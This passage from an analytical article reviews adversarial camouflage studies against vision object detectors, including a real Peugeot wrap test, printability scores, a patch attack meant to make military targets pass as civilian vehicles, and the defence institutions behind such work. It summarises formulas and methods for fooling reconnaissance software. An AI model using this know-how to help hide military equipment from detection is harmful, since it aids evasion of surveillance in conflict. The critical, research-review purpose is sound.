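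R-PGA had the lowest score in every column, but its lead is smaller than Lou and colleagues claim. They compare its 28.4% average with 34.5% for RAUCA, which they call the best competitor, although *ACTIVE* averaged 32.8%. Their cameras were also 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal, so the test leaves out level views, where bare tyres had made other textures less effective in simulation.

### Colours that a printer can't reproduce

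A screen makes colours by mixing red, green and blue light, while a printer uses cyan, magenta, yellow and black inks that absorb part of the light. These inks cannot reproduce some of the bright, saturated colours on a screen, so the printer substitutes the closest colours it can make. If the program has chosen many unprintable colours, the printed texture will differ from the one it tested.

The non-printability score (NPS), the sum of each colour's distance from the nearest printable one, estimates the size of this difference. Di and colleagues write it as

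$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{p \in T}\; \min_{c \in C} \lVert p-c \rVert$$

where $p$ is the colour of a pixel in the texture $T$, and $C$ is the set of colours that the printer can make.

A bright green in a texture might have red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0), while the nearest printable green is (0, 0.65, 0.30). The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.35^2+0.30^2}$, or 0.46. If the texture has 10 pixels of this green and 90 pixels of a grey that is 0.02 from the nearest printable colour, the distances over all 100 pixels add up to 4.6 + 1.8, or 6.4.

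The total score depends on the texture's size as well as its colours. Enlarging a picture to four times as many pixels roughly quadruples the score, so a designer has to compare textures of the same size or divide each score by the number of pixels.

A low score doesn't guarantee that the pattern survives printing, either. Suppose two neighbouring patches have green values of 0.95 and 0.85, and the printer can't go above 0.75. Both print at 0.75, with errors of 0.20 and 0.10, and the edge between them disappears. Another printer might darken both patches by 0.15, which gives the same total error of 0.30 but keeps the edge. A detector could respond very differently to the two prints.

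Di and colleagues say that designers typically measure the distance between colours in CIE Lab, a colour space where equal distances look like about equal differences to people. This helps judge how faithful a print looks, but a detector works with the camera's red, green and blue values, and a difference that people barely notice could still affect its score.

The papers also use the score at different stages. ASA and AP-PA include it in the loss, so the program searches for a pattern that is both printable and effective. Di and colleagues apply it to the finished design and say that colours can be adjusted if necessary while preserving the attack as far as possible. They don't report the score for their car or say whether they changed any colours, so it is unclear how much the printer contributed to the weak result.

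Reflections can cause errors, as ink can, so the team printed on matte PVC film. Glossy film would reflect sunlight and hide parts of the pattern, as the simulated metallic bodywork had done to FCA's texture.

### Fitting a texture to the wrong car

Di and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology posted their study on 30 March 2026 as a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed. They say it is, to their knowledge, the first attempt to measure the effect of a full-coverage texture on a real vehicle. The earlier overhead tests in Adelaide also used real cars, but only with roof sheets and strips on the ground.

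Members of the same team had computed the texture against YOLOv3 for a different car in an earlier study. They had to adapt the design because the Peugeot 307's panels are shaped differently.

They began by matching the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars on their flat texture maps. For each part, a formula turns, stretches and moves the points:

$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

Here $u_s$ is a point on the old map and $u_t$ is the matching point on the new one. $D$ sets the direction, $S$ stretches the map horizontally and vertically, and $t$ moves it. If the new door is 1.5 times as wide on the map, just as high, and 0.1 further to the right, a point at (0.2, 0.4) moves to (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1, 0.4), or (0.4, 0.4).

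The program then turned and resized the pattern on each part separately, scaling it equally in both directions to avoid distortion. This left visible breaks where the parts met. To remove them, the team used Poisson fusion, which preserves the differences between neighbouring colours inside a part while matching its edges to the adjoining part. Matching the edges can shift colours well inside the part.

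The pattern was also too small, because the team had made it for models at about 1:24 scale. They enlarged it with SwinIR, a neural network that adds plausible detail to a blurred picture. SwinIR is designed to produce sharp images, and a sharp pattern won't necessarily fool a detector.

None of these steps includes a check of the effect on a detector, so the program could not correct any damage they caused. The researchers attribute part of the weak result to stretching, cropping and blending. They could have measured this loss by rendering the adapted texture on a 3D Peugeot and comparing the result with the original design on the original car, but they report no such test.

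### What the detectors missed in daylight

The team parked the Peugeot facing north, south, east and west. They photographed it while walking round it at two distances, and also from a roof about two storeys up. The main set contains 394 photographs, taken before and after the car was wrapped. The detectors were ordinary versions trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and the confidence threshold was 0.25.

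The table gives AP50 and the miss rate in percent. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error for the change in miss rate, assuming each set has 197 independent photographs with one car in each.

| Detector | AP50: bare | AP50: wrapped | Miss rate: bare | Miss rate: wrapped | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87 | 17.00 | +13.13 | ±5.9 |
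| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66 | 10.50 | +5.84 | ±5.2 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39 | 7.35 | +2.96 | ±4.6 |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10 | 12.70 | −1.40 | ±6.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60 | 10.40 | −3.20 | ±6.4 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00 | 2.50 | +2.50 | ±2.2 |

YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car about four times as often as the bare one, but still found it 83% of the time. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car slightly less often. The wrap raised the miss rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the six detectors.

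Only YOLOv5's increase is clearly too large to be chance. Its miss rate itself, 17%, has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true rate under these conditions could be from 12% to 22%. YOLOv8's increase is barely larger than its margin of error. RT-DETR's increase corresponds to about five photographs, too few for a margin calculated this way to be reliable. The changes for YOLO11, SSD and Faster R-CNN could be chance.

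The real uncertainty is probably larger because, as in a viewpoint sweep, neighbouring photographs are not separate trials.

Making and fitting the film took about a week, so the light and weather could have changed between the two sets of photographs, and the photographers could not reproduce their exact positions. Di and colleagues suggest this delay as one reason why SSD and Faster R-CNN missed fewer wrapped cars. But if the delay can lower a miss rate by 3 points, it could also explain YOLO11's entire 3-point increase.

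Photographing a second, unwrapped Peugeot beside the first would have removed most of this problem. The experiment also has no random-pattern wrap as a control. The researchers say the cost of wrapping a car limits how many versions a team can try.

The three YOLO models performed almost equally well on the bare car, but YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car most often and YOLO11 least often. A plausible explanation is that the team computed the texture against YOLOv3, and its effect faded as later versions moved further from that design.

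AP50 barely fell for most detectors, but the paper treats the drop in all six as confirmation that the camouflage works. At a threshold of 0.25, however, SSD missed 12.7% of wrapped cars, even though its AP50 was 98.5%. Both figures can be right only if SSD drew boxes on nearly all the missed cars but gave them scores below 0.25. YOLOv5 must also have drawn such boxes on some of the cars it missed, so a lower threshold would have let both detectors find more of the cars.

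In some successful attacks, the detector drew no box. In others, it labelled the car a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. Bare wheels, windows and headlights sometimes led the detector to choose a related label. The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened. In one failed attack, the detector still found the car, but its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.74.

### From the simulator to the street

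Di and colleagues compare these results with simulation and scale-model tests of the original texture. The table gives miss rates in percent, before and after adding the camouflage:

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 | 31.56 → 19.84 | 3.87 → 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 4.66 → 10.50 |
| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 | 32.78 → 62.78 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

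For YOLOv5, the increase shrank from 30.7 points in simulation to 13.1 on the real car, a loss of 57%, which the paper rounds to about 60%. The paper doesn't mention the larger losses for the other two detectors, 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR.

The baselines also differ, since YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars without camouflage but only 4% of the real ones. The attack success rate, which corrects for this difference, was 43% in simulation and 14% on the real car, so by this measure the attack on YOLOv5 lost 68% of its effectiveness.

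The order of the detectors also reversed between the two tests. In simulation, the camouflage raised RT-DETR's miss rate most and YOLOv5's least, but the opposite happened on the real car. Someone using the simulator to choose the detector most resistant to this camouflage would therefore have picked YOLOv5, which was the least resistant on the street.

This reversal also counts against one of the paper's explanations. Di and colleagues suggest that RT-DETR resisted the wrap because transformers rely more on an object's overall shape than on local texture. A general preference for shape should also have helped the same kind of detector in the other tests, but it missed 63% of the camouflaged cars in simulation and 63% of the camouflaged scale models.

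The paper describes the camouflage's effect as weakening steadily from simulation to scale model to real car. The results for RT-DETR and YOLOv8 fit this description, but those for YOLOv5 don't, because it missed fewer scale models with camouflage than without.

YOLOv5's precision on the scale models fell from 97% to 45%. For every 100 camouflaged models, it would have found about 80 and drawn about 97 false boxes. The camouflage clearly disturbed the detector but didn't hide most of the models, and the paper doesn't explain where the false boxes came from.

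The effect on the real car looks even weaker on a stricter measure, average precision over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, which rewards accurately placed boxes. This score fell by only 2 points for YOLOv5, and it rose from 87.9% to 88.4% for YOLOv8 and from 88.3% to 90.7% for RT-DETR.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality, because the car's shape, the surroundings and the camera positions also changed, and the team stretched and enlarged the texture. A texture computed for the Peugeot itself might have done better, and so might a newer method such as RAUCA. One adapted texture lost most of its effect on a real car, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of that loss was avoidable.

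### Evening and drone photographs

The team took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5's miss rate fell from 17.0% in the main set to 7.6%, Faster R-CNN's from 10.4% to 0.5%, and SSD's from 12.7% to zero. Di and colleagues conclude that low light weakens the camouflage because the camera records less of its detail.

That may be true, and it would agree with the low-light results for Lou and colleagues' models. But weaker camouflage can't explain the whole improvement. In the main set, Faster R-CNN missed 13.6% of the bare cars and SSD missed 14.1%. If dusk had only cancelled the camouflage, their miss rates should have returned to about those levels, but they fell almost to zero. The evening photographs must have been easier for some other reason, perhaps the camera positions or the background. The team took no evening photographs of the bare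 car, so the effect of the light remains unknown.

The paper's strongest claim is that the camouflage is especially effective from overhead, which the researchers say reveals a fundamental weakness in all these types of detector. They took 26 photographs with a small drone and give examples in which YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and both YOLOv9 and DETR a cell phone. They argue that the roof carries a large area of the pattern and that an overhead camera can't see the wheels and grille.

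The geometry is reasonable, but the 26 photographs show only that mistakes occurred. Without a reported miss rate, they can't support so broad a conclusion. The paper also gives no overhead results for the bare car, even though a detector in the PAV-Camou tests labelled an unpainted simulated car a "cell phone" from directly above.

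## Why Chinese defence authors describe the work as concealment

Some defence researchers in China present computed patterns as a way to protect military equipment, although detectors still found the wrapped Peugeot in most photographs. The clearest case is *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025). They work at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state-owned developer of rockets and missiles, and want to protect valuable targets from reconnaissance software. Researchers at two Chinese army universities have published a similar calculation as a warning about self-driving cars, so an author's employer is a poor guide to the author's stated purpose.

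### Who employs the authors

The affiliations on the papers fall into three groups:

| Kind of institution | Institution | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Chinese Academy of Military Science | FCA, ASA, DE_DAC |
| Military | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | ASA |
| Military | Army Engineering University, Army Military Transportation University | CAC |
| Defence company | China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) | CAC, DCI |
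| Defence company | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | Yang and colleagues |
| Civilian university | Beihang University | DAS, DCI |
| Civilian university | Northwestern Polytechnical University | AP-PA, CBA, FPA |
| Civilian university | Harbin Institute of Technology | RAUCA |
| Civilian university | Zhejiang University | FCA |
| Civilian university | Sun Yat-sen University | R-PGA |
| Civilian university | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | UYE |

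Several papers cross these lines. Seven of the eight CAC authors worked at army universities, and the eighth worked at CETC's 28th Research Institute in Nanjing. That institute also appeared as an entrant on a publicity poster for a military AI contest, as Clay (2021), in *The PLA's AI Competitions*, noted. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, and Clay is a researcher at a US Air Force institute that studies it.)

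A university can be run as a civilian institution and still do research that the military uses. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, entered a 2023 Chinese navy contest on recognising targets from electronic and underwater-acoustic signals, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

An affiliation doesn't reveal who asked for the work or paid for it, either. Yang and colleagues name no funder.

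### Driving safety and reconnaissance

In its introduction, *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* describes adversarial examples as a serious concern in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, and mentions no military use. The paper uses false labels that matter in traffic. The DCI benchmark, whose longer paper has at least one CETC author, also concerns road vehicles.

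Yang and colleagues begin with the battlefield, where they say unmanned systems are becoming more capable and automated reconnaissance is already fairly mature and widely used. They conclude that research on misleading this reconnaissance is urgent. Their paper appeared in *Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a Chinese engineering journal, whereas the CAC paper appeared at an international AI conference.

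The choice of outlet probably explains part of the contrast. Self-driving cars are a standard example at AI conferences, and free tools such as CARLA and detectors trained on everyday photographs suit them. An army transport university may also have ordinary reasons to care about road vehicles, though the lead author's department there was Watercraft Power, which suggests neither road safety nor concealment. A stated concern for road safety could be sincere, convenient or both, and the method would be the same in each case.

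### Why an algorithm counts as an observer

The argument for calling this work concealment is roughly that camouflage has to defeat whatever is looking for the target. Drones and satellites collect more pictures than people can examine, so software screens them first and passes on those that seem to contain a target. A pattern that makes the software miss a tank therefore serves the same purpose as a camouflage net, even if the paint looks strange to a person standing beside it.

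The first part of this argument also appears outside China. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf describe searching camera streams by hand as tedious and exhausting. They add that human operators are few and often have to watch several streams at once.

When software searches pictures before people do, paint that keeps the software from flagging a vehicle can also hide it from the people. In a hypothetical example, a drone takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a vehicle, and the analysts have time to look at 500. The software flags 95 of the vehicles and raises 400 false alarms, so the analysts can check every flagged picture. Paint then cuts the number of flagged vehicles to 40. This leaves the analysts time for 60 extra pictures, but only 60 of the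 9,560 unflagged pictures contain a vehicle. If they choose at random, they will find less than half a vehicle on average.

The reasoning for calling this concealment is much weaker when an operator watches the same video live and the software only draws boxes on it. The painted vehicle is still visible on the screen, so the missing box matters only if the operator has stopped looking for anything the software hasn't marked.

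Adversarial camouflage also has to work against detectors that an opponent can replace without warning. Traditional camouflage doesn't have this difficulty, because human eyesight is much the same in every army and doesn't change from year to year.

van Lier and colleagues list ways in which an attacker might get hold of a military model: an insider at a partner organisation, theft over a network, or reverse engineering of captured hardware. They also point out that a military system may use an open-source model, which anyone can study, though the attacker would still have to guess which one. Because military systems have several layers of security, they think a white-box attack on one would generally be unlikely to succeed. Yang and colleagues don't discuss how a user of their method would learn what software the other side runs.

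### What the launch-vehicle academy means by camouflage

Yang and colleagues distinguish "deception" (欺骗), in which the software gives the target any wrong label, from "camouflage" (伪装), in which it gives the target a specific wrong label chosen in advance. In their experiments, that label is a civilian vehicle. All successful camouflage is therefore also deception. In everyday English, this kind of camouflage would be a disguise, since the object stays in view under a false identity.

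The attack targets image classifiers, not detectors. The researchers built two, using the older networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The images of military targets, 26,200 for training and 1,200 for testing, came from a contest called "Huiyan Action". Their 20 categories include main battle tanks, howitzers, early-warning aircraft and amphibious assault ships, but also airliners. The images of civilian vehicles, 1,450 for training and 169 for testing, came from Stanford Cars, a public collection.

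The program starts with a random patch and uses the classifier's gradient to improve it step by step. Its loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{target} + \alpha L_{ori}$$

The first part pulls the picture towards the label "civilian vehicle", and the second pushes it away from its true label. With $\alpha$ set to 0.25, the pull counts four times as much as the push. When the researchers removed the pull, the classifiers still misclassified 92.3% of the pictures but labelled none of them as civilian vehicles.

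The program also moves and turns the patch at random. It combines patch and picture as

$$X_{adv} = M \odot patch + X_{ori}$$

where $X_{ori}$ is the original picture and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The plus sign matters. A sticker replaces the colours beneath it, whereas this patch raises or lowers the brightness values already in the picture, by up to 60 levels out of 255.

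### What its tests measured

The researchers computed patches against each classifier in turn and tested them on the two classifiers jointly. The table shows the percentage of pictures that received any wrong label and the percentage labelled as civilian vehicles. "Size" is the share of the picture that the patch covers, and "strength" is the largest change it makes to a brightness value.

| Size | Strength | VGG patch: any wrong label | VGG patch: civilian | ResNet patch: any wrong label | ResNet patch: civilian |
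|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 60 | 57.3 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 10 | 52.7 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 30 | 73.4 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 60 | 94.0 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 28.9 |

With the largest and strongest VGG patch, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 6.0%. The running text gives the camouflage rate for that patch as 38.2% instead of 42.5%. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's claimed lead of 30.9 points over GDPA, a rival method, fits only the higher figure.

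The 94% deception rate overstates how well the patch protects a target. It counts every wrong label, but only 42.5% of the pictures were labelled as civilian vehicles. The other 51.5% appear to have been labelled as other types of target, and an analyst would still want to look at a tank reported as a howitzer. The camouflage rate, which counts only the civilian labels, is more relevant to hiding a target. It was close to zero unless the patch was both large and strong. Splitting the large circle into four smaller ones with the same total area reduced it from 42.5% to 24.3%.

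The weakest VGG patch made about half the answers wrong, and enlarging it to six times the area hardly changed that. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two classifiers' answers. If the reported accuracy is an average of the two, a patch that always fooled the VGG classifier and never fooled the ResNet one would give 47.9%, close to the 48.1% they report. Half of the effect would then come from a single classifier that the designers had built and could fully inspect.

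The paper's overall score is hard to interpret because only half of it depends on the two success rates. The other half depends on how little the patch distorts the picture, so leaving every picture unaltered would score about 0.51. The best patch scored 0.70, and many of the ResNet patches scored below 0.51.

All the tests were digital, and it's difficult to see how anyone could reproduce the most successful one with paint. A circle covering 60% of a square picture is 87% as wide as the picture, so on a photograph of an aircraft in flight, much of it would lie on the sky. The researchers didn't print their patches, though they describe printed patches as suitable for real-world attacks.

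They also tested the method on YOLOv5 with overhead pictures of ships, using patches that covered less than 2% of each ship's box. Recall fell from 33.7% to 16.2% at a confidence threshold of 0.7. The detector was already missing two-thirds of the ships without patches, and the patches hid about half of the rest. The results use the label "boat" from the standard label set for everyday photographs, so the detector may never have been trained on overhead views of ships. The test did not include a random patch for comparison.

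### Who ran the Huiyan contest

The contest data link this paper to the Chinese military, but it is uncertain how closely. Yang and colleagues say that NUDT and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, hosted the "Huiyan Action" National Intelligent Algorithm Confrontation Challenge.

Huiyan (慧眼, roughly "discerning eyes") is also the name of a military programme for finding new technology. The Equipment Development Department of China's Central Military Commission leads it, according to its 2023 call for entries, *2023 年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告*. The call invites universities, private companies and research institutes outside the usual defence suppliers to submit inventions with military uses. It doesn't mention an algorithm contest.

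CSET's survey of Chinese military competitions lists a contest with the same name, apart from the word "Huiyan". The contest's stated aim was to select the best algorithms and teams and to build an open-source platform for attack and defence in military AI. The entry doesn't name a host or mention the Equipment Development Department.

According to Clay, the department hosted an AI contest in 2020 on planning joint operations, with NUDT as a co-organiser. The attacking side's software had to strike command posts on two islands. A similar arrangement for the Huiyan contest is plausible, but the evidence is a shared name and a familiar partner, which don't show that the department ran or paid for it.

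### What happens when the defender retrains

The simplest way to counter a known camouflage pattern is to retrain the detector on correctly labelled pictures of vehicles painted with it. If the same pattern keeps appearing, the detector may learn to treat it as a sign of a vehicle, and the paint then makes the vehicle easier to detect.

Yang and colleagues include such a step. To make the classifiers more resistant, they added 1,200 attacked pictures, about 4% of the total, to the training data, labelled with their true categories. They don't report accuracy with and without this step, so its benefit is unknown. It is also unclear whether the classifiers whose accuracy fell to 6.0% had already been through it. If they had, training on old patches gave little protection against new ones. The number of attacked pictures equals the number of test pictures from the contest. If the researchers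 made one set from the other, the classifiers would have been trained on the test pictures.

During training, each picture had a 25% chance of having a rectangle replaced with random values. The rectangle covered between 5% and 25% of the picture. The classifiers had therefore been trained on pictures with meaningless blocks of colour, and the computed patches still misled them. This makes it less likely that any large blotch would have worked as well, although a test with random patches of the same size and strength would have been better evidence.

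A defender can also switch to another detector, which weakened the camouflage in the 2026 tests. The wrapped Peugeot escaped YOLO11 less than half as often as the older YOLOv5, and the R-PGA texture was far less effective against DINO than against YOLOv3. Nobody had trained YOLO11 or DINO to resist these textures, so the figures measure only the effect of switching detectors. Training the new detectors on the textures might widen the gap.

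Detectors can also be updated faster than camouflage. The wrap for one Peugeot took about a week to make and fit, while an army can send a retrained model to all its drones as a file. But retraining requires correctly labelled pictures of the new pattern, and a pattern that works will be under-represented in the images the detector collects. An army that keeps a pattern in reserve may therefore get some use out of it before the other side can respond, though this doesn't show that the pattern would provide permanent concealment.

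### Video, other sensors and people

Most camouflage tests score single images, but a reconnaissance drone records video. If paint lowers the chance of detection to 30% in each frame, and the frames are independent, the detector will find the vehicle at least once in five frames 83% of the time. If the software requires at least three detections in five frames, a common way to suppress false alarms, it will raise an alarm only 16% of the time. The operator's choice of rule can matter as much as the paint. YOLOv5 detected the wrapped Peugeot in 83% of daylight frames, and at that rate the stricter rule would still raise an alarm 96% of the time.

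Frames from real video aren't independent. A parked vehicle with its best-camouflaged side to the camera could stay hidden until the camera moves, while a moving vehicle keeps showing new sides. In the videos that van Lier and colleagues used, each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across at about 16 km/h. At that speed it turns through roughly 300 degrees in a one-minute video, so the video is likely to include any angle where the camouflage is weak.

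Those videos include mid-wave infrared footage, which records heat. The Dutch team altered the image file, so it could attack infrared pictures as easily as ordinary ones. Paint designed for a colour camera does not give the same control over how warm an engine looks at night. The PLA is itself working on combined sensors. According to Clay, a 2020 Rocket Force contest included aligning images from different kinds of remote sensor.

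Concealment also has to work against people who look at the image. CAC set no limit on how far its texture could depart from the original paint, on the reasoning that the change would hardly stop a person from recognising the object. That was reasonable for CAC's purpose, but it means the pattern can conceal an object only where nobody looks at the picture.

A false label can also be implausible. Yang and colleagues tried to make all 20 categories, including amphibious assault ships, look like civilian vehicles. A warship labelled as a car would puzzle an analyst, and a simple automatic check of size or location could catch the error. A transport aircraft on a runway presents the same problem. The disguise makes most sense for tanks and howitzers on a road, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

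### Concealment or a test of one's own software

The same calculation can also help the army that uses the detector. Engineers who want a reliable detector need to know what makes it fail, and they usually find out by computing an attack. On this reading, the stated purpose of papers like CAC and DCI is the real one, and the defence institutions behind them are studying a weakness in systems they will use themselves.

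The PLA has good reason to care about that weakness because it is building its own recognition software. Clay reported that the first "Tianzhi Cup", a 2019 contest run by what was then the PLA's Strategic Support Force, asked entrants to detect and recognise objects in remote-sensing images. The contest that supplied Yang and colleagues' data included both attack and defence in its stated aim. Four of the paper's five authors list AI security as a research interest, and none lists camouflage.

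The robustness reading fits this paper badly, though. The authors write of protecting high-value targets and improving the survival of the camouflaged object. All eight of their results tables concern the attack, and they didn't measure their one defensive step. It is reasonable to take them at their word about the purpose. The robustness reading is stronger for CAC, whose introduction covers only risks to civilian systems, and stronger still for DCI, which is a benchmark. Even so, anyone can use a texture published as a warning for camouflage.

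### Defence research in other countries

Defence researchers outside China also do this work. Yang and colleagues cite two papers from a Western conference series on AI in defence as precedents for military use, one on camouflage for naval vessels (2019) and one on hiding aircraft from overhead detectors (2020). Richard den Hollander, a co-author of the 2020 paper, also co-wrote the TNO study with van Lier.

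The study by van Lier and colleagues is the nearest comparison, since it is also digital and assumes full knowledge of the model. They used a public set of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a self-propelled gun, filmed from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away. They trained YOLOv3 to find the vehicles, then computed one faint pattern to lay over the whole picture, changing each brightness value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

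The pattern generalised well within this collection. The researchers computed it only from vehicles at 1,500 metres, and it reduced the detector's mean average precision at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. The reduction was also above 95% when they computed the pattern from two vehicles and tested it on the other seven. They included the controls that Yang and colleagues left out, a pattern of random noise and a shuffled version of the computed pattern.

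They describe the result as a danger to their own side's equipment. An attacker would have to break into the camera or its data stream, perhaps during maintenance or a software update, and add a pattern that the operator can't see. They call this a worst case and hope the work will help others design detectors that resist such attacks. The vehicle itself doesn't change, so this is closer to sabotaging a sensor than to camouflage.

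South Korea's Agency for Defense Development contributed to *ACTIVE*, which is closer to the Chinese papers in method, and the US Army Research Laboratory took part in the study of repainted photographs. Defence institutions in several countries are therefore doing the same kind of research. The clearest difference is that Yang and colleagues more openly describe it as protection for military targets.

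### From a published method to equipment in service

None of these papers reports that any armed force has painted a vehicle or aircraft in such a pattern for operational use. The Huiyan programme gives some idea of how much development remains, whether or not the contest belongs to it. *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a guide to research funding on the website of Nanchang Hangkong University, describes the programme's two tracks. Ideas that need more development can usually get up to 2 million yuan for at most two years. Relatively mature technology, which the military expects to put into equipment within one or two years, can usually get up to 10 million yuan. A method that has worked only on edited pictures would presumably belong on the first track.

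A project is likely to leave less public evidence as it becomes more practical. The Equipment Development Department asks applicants to its programme to burn their files to a disc and submit them through channels for classified material. A trial on real armoured vehicles would be at least as sensitive as those files. The lack of published trials is therefore only weak evidence that none has taken place, though it gives no reason to think that any has.

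Lists of military contests are also inconclusive. None of CSET's summaries of 14 PLA challenges announced in 2023 and 2024 mentions camouflage, while drones and counter-drone measures are prominent. But CSET warns that its documents are a small fraction of all Chinese military procurement documents from those years.

A purchase notice for computed vehicle wraps, or a unit's report of a trial, would be stronger evidence. A photograph of an oddly painted tank would prove little, because ordinary pixelated camouflage also looks computer-made. An analyst with several such photographs could run several detectors on them and on pictures of the same type of tank in standard paint, taken at similar distances and in similar light. A large, consistent difference in detection rates would at least justify a closer look.
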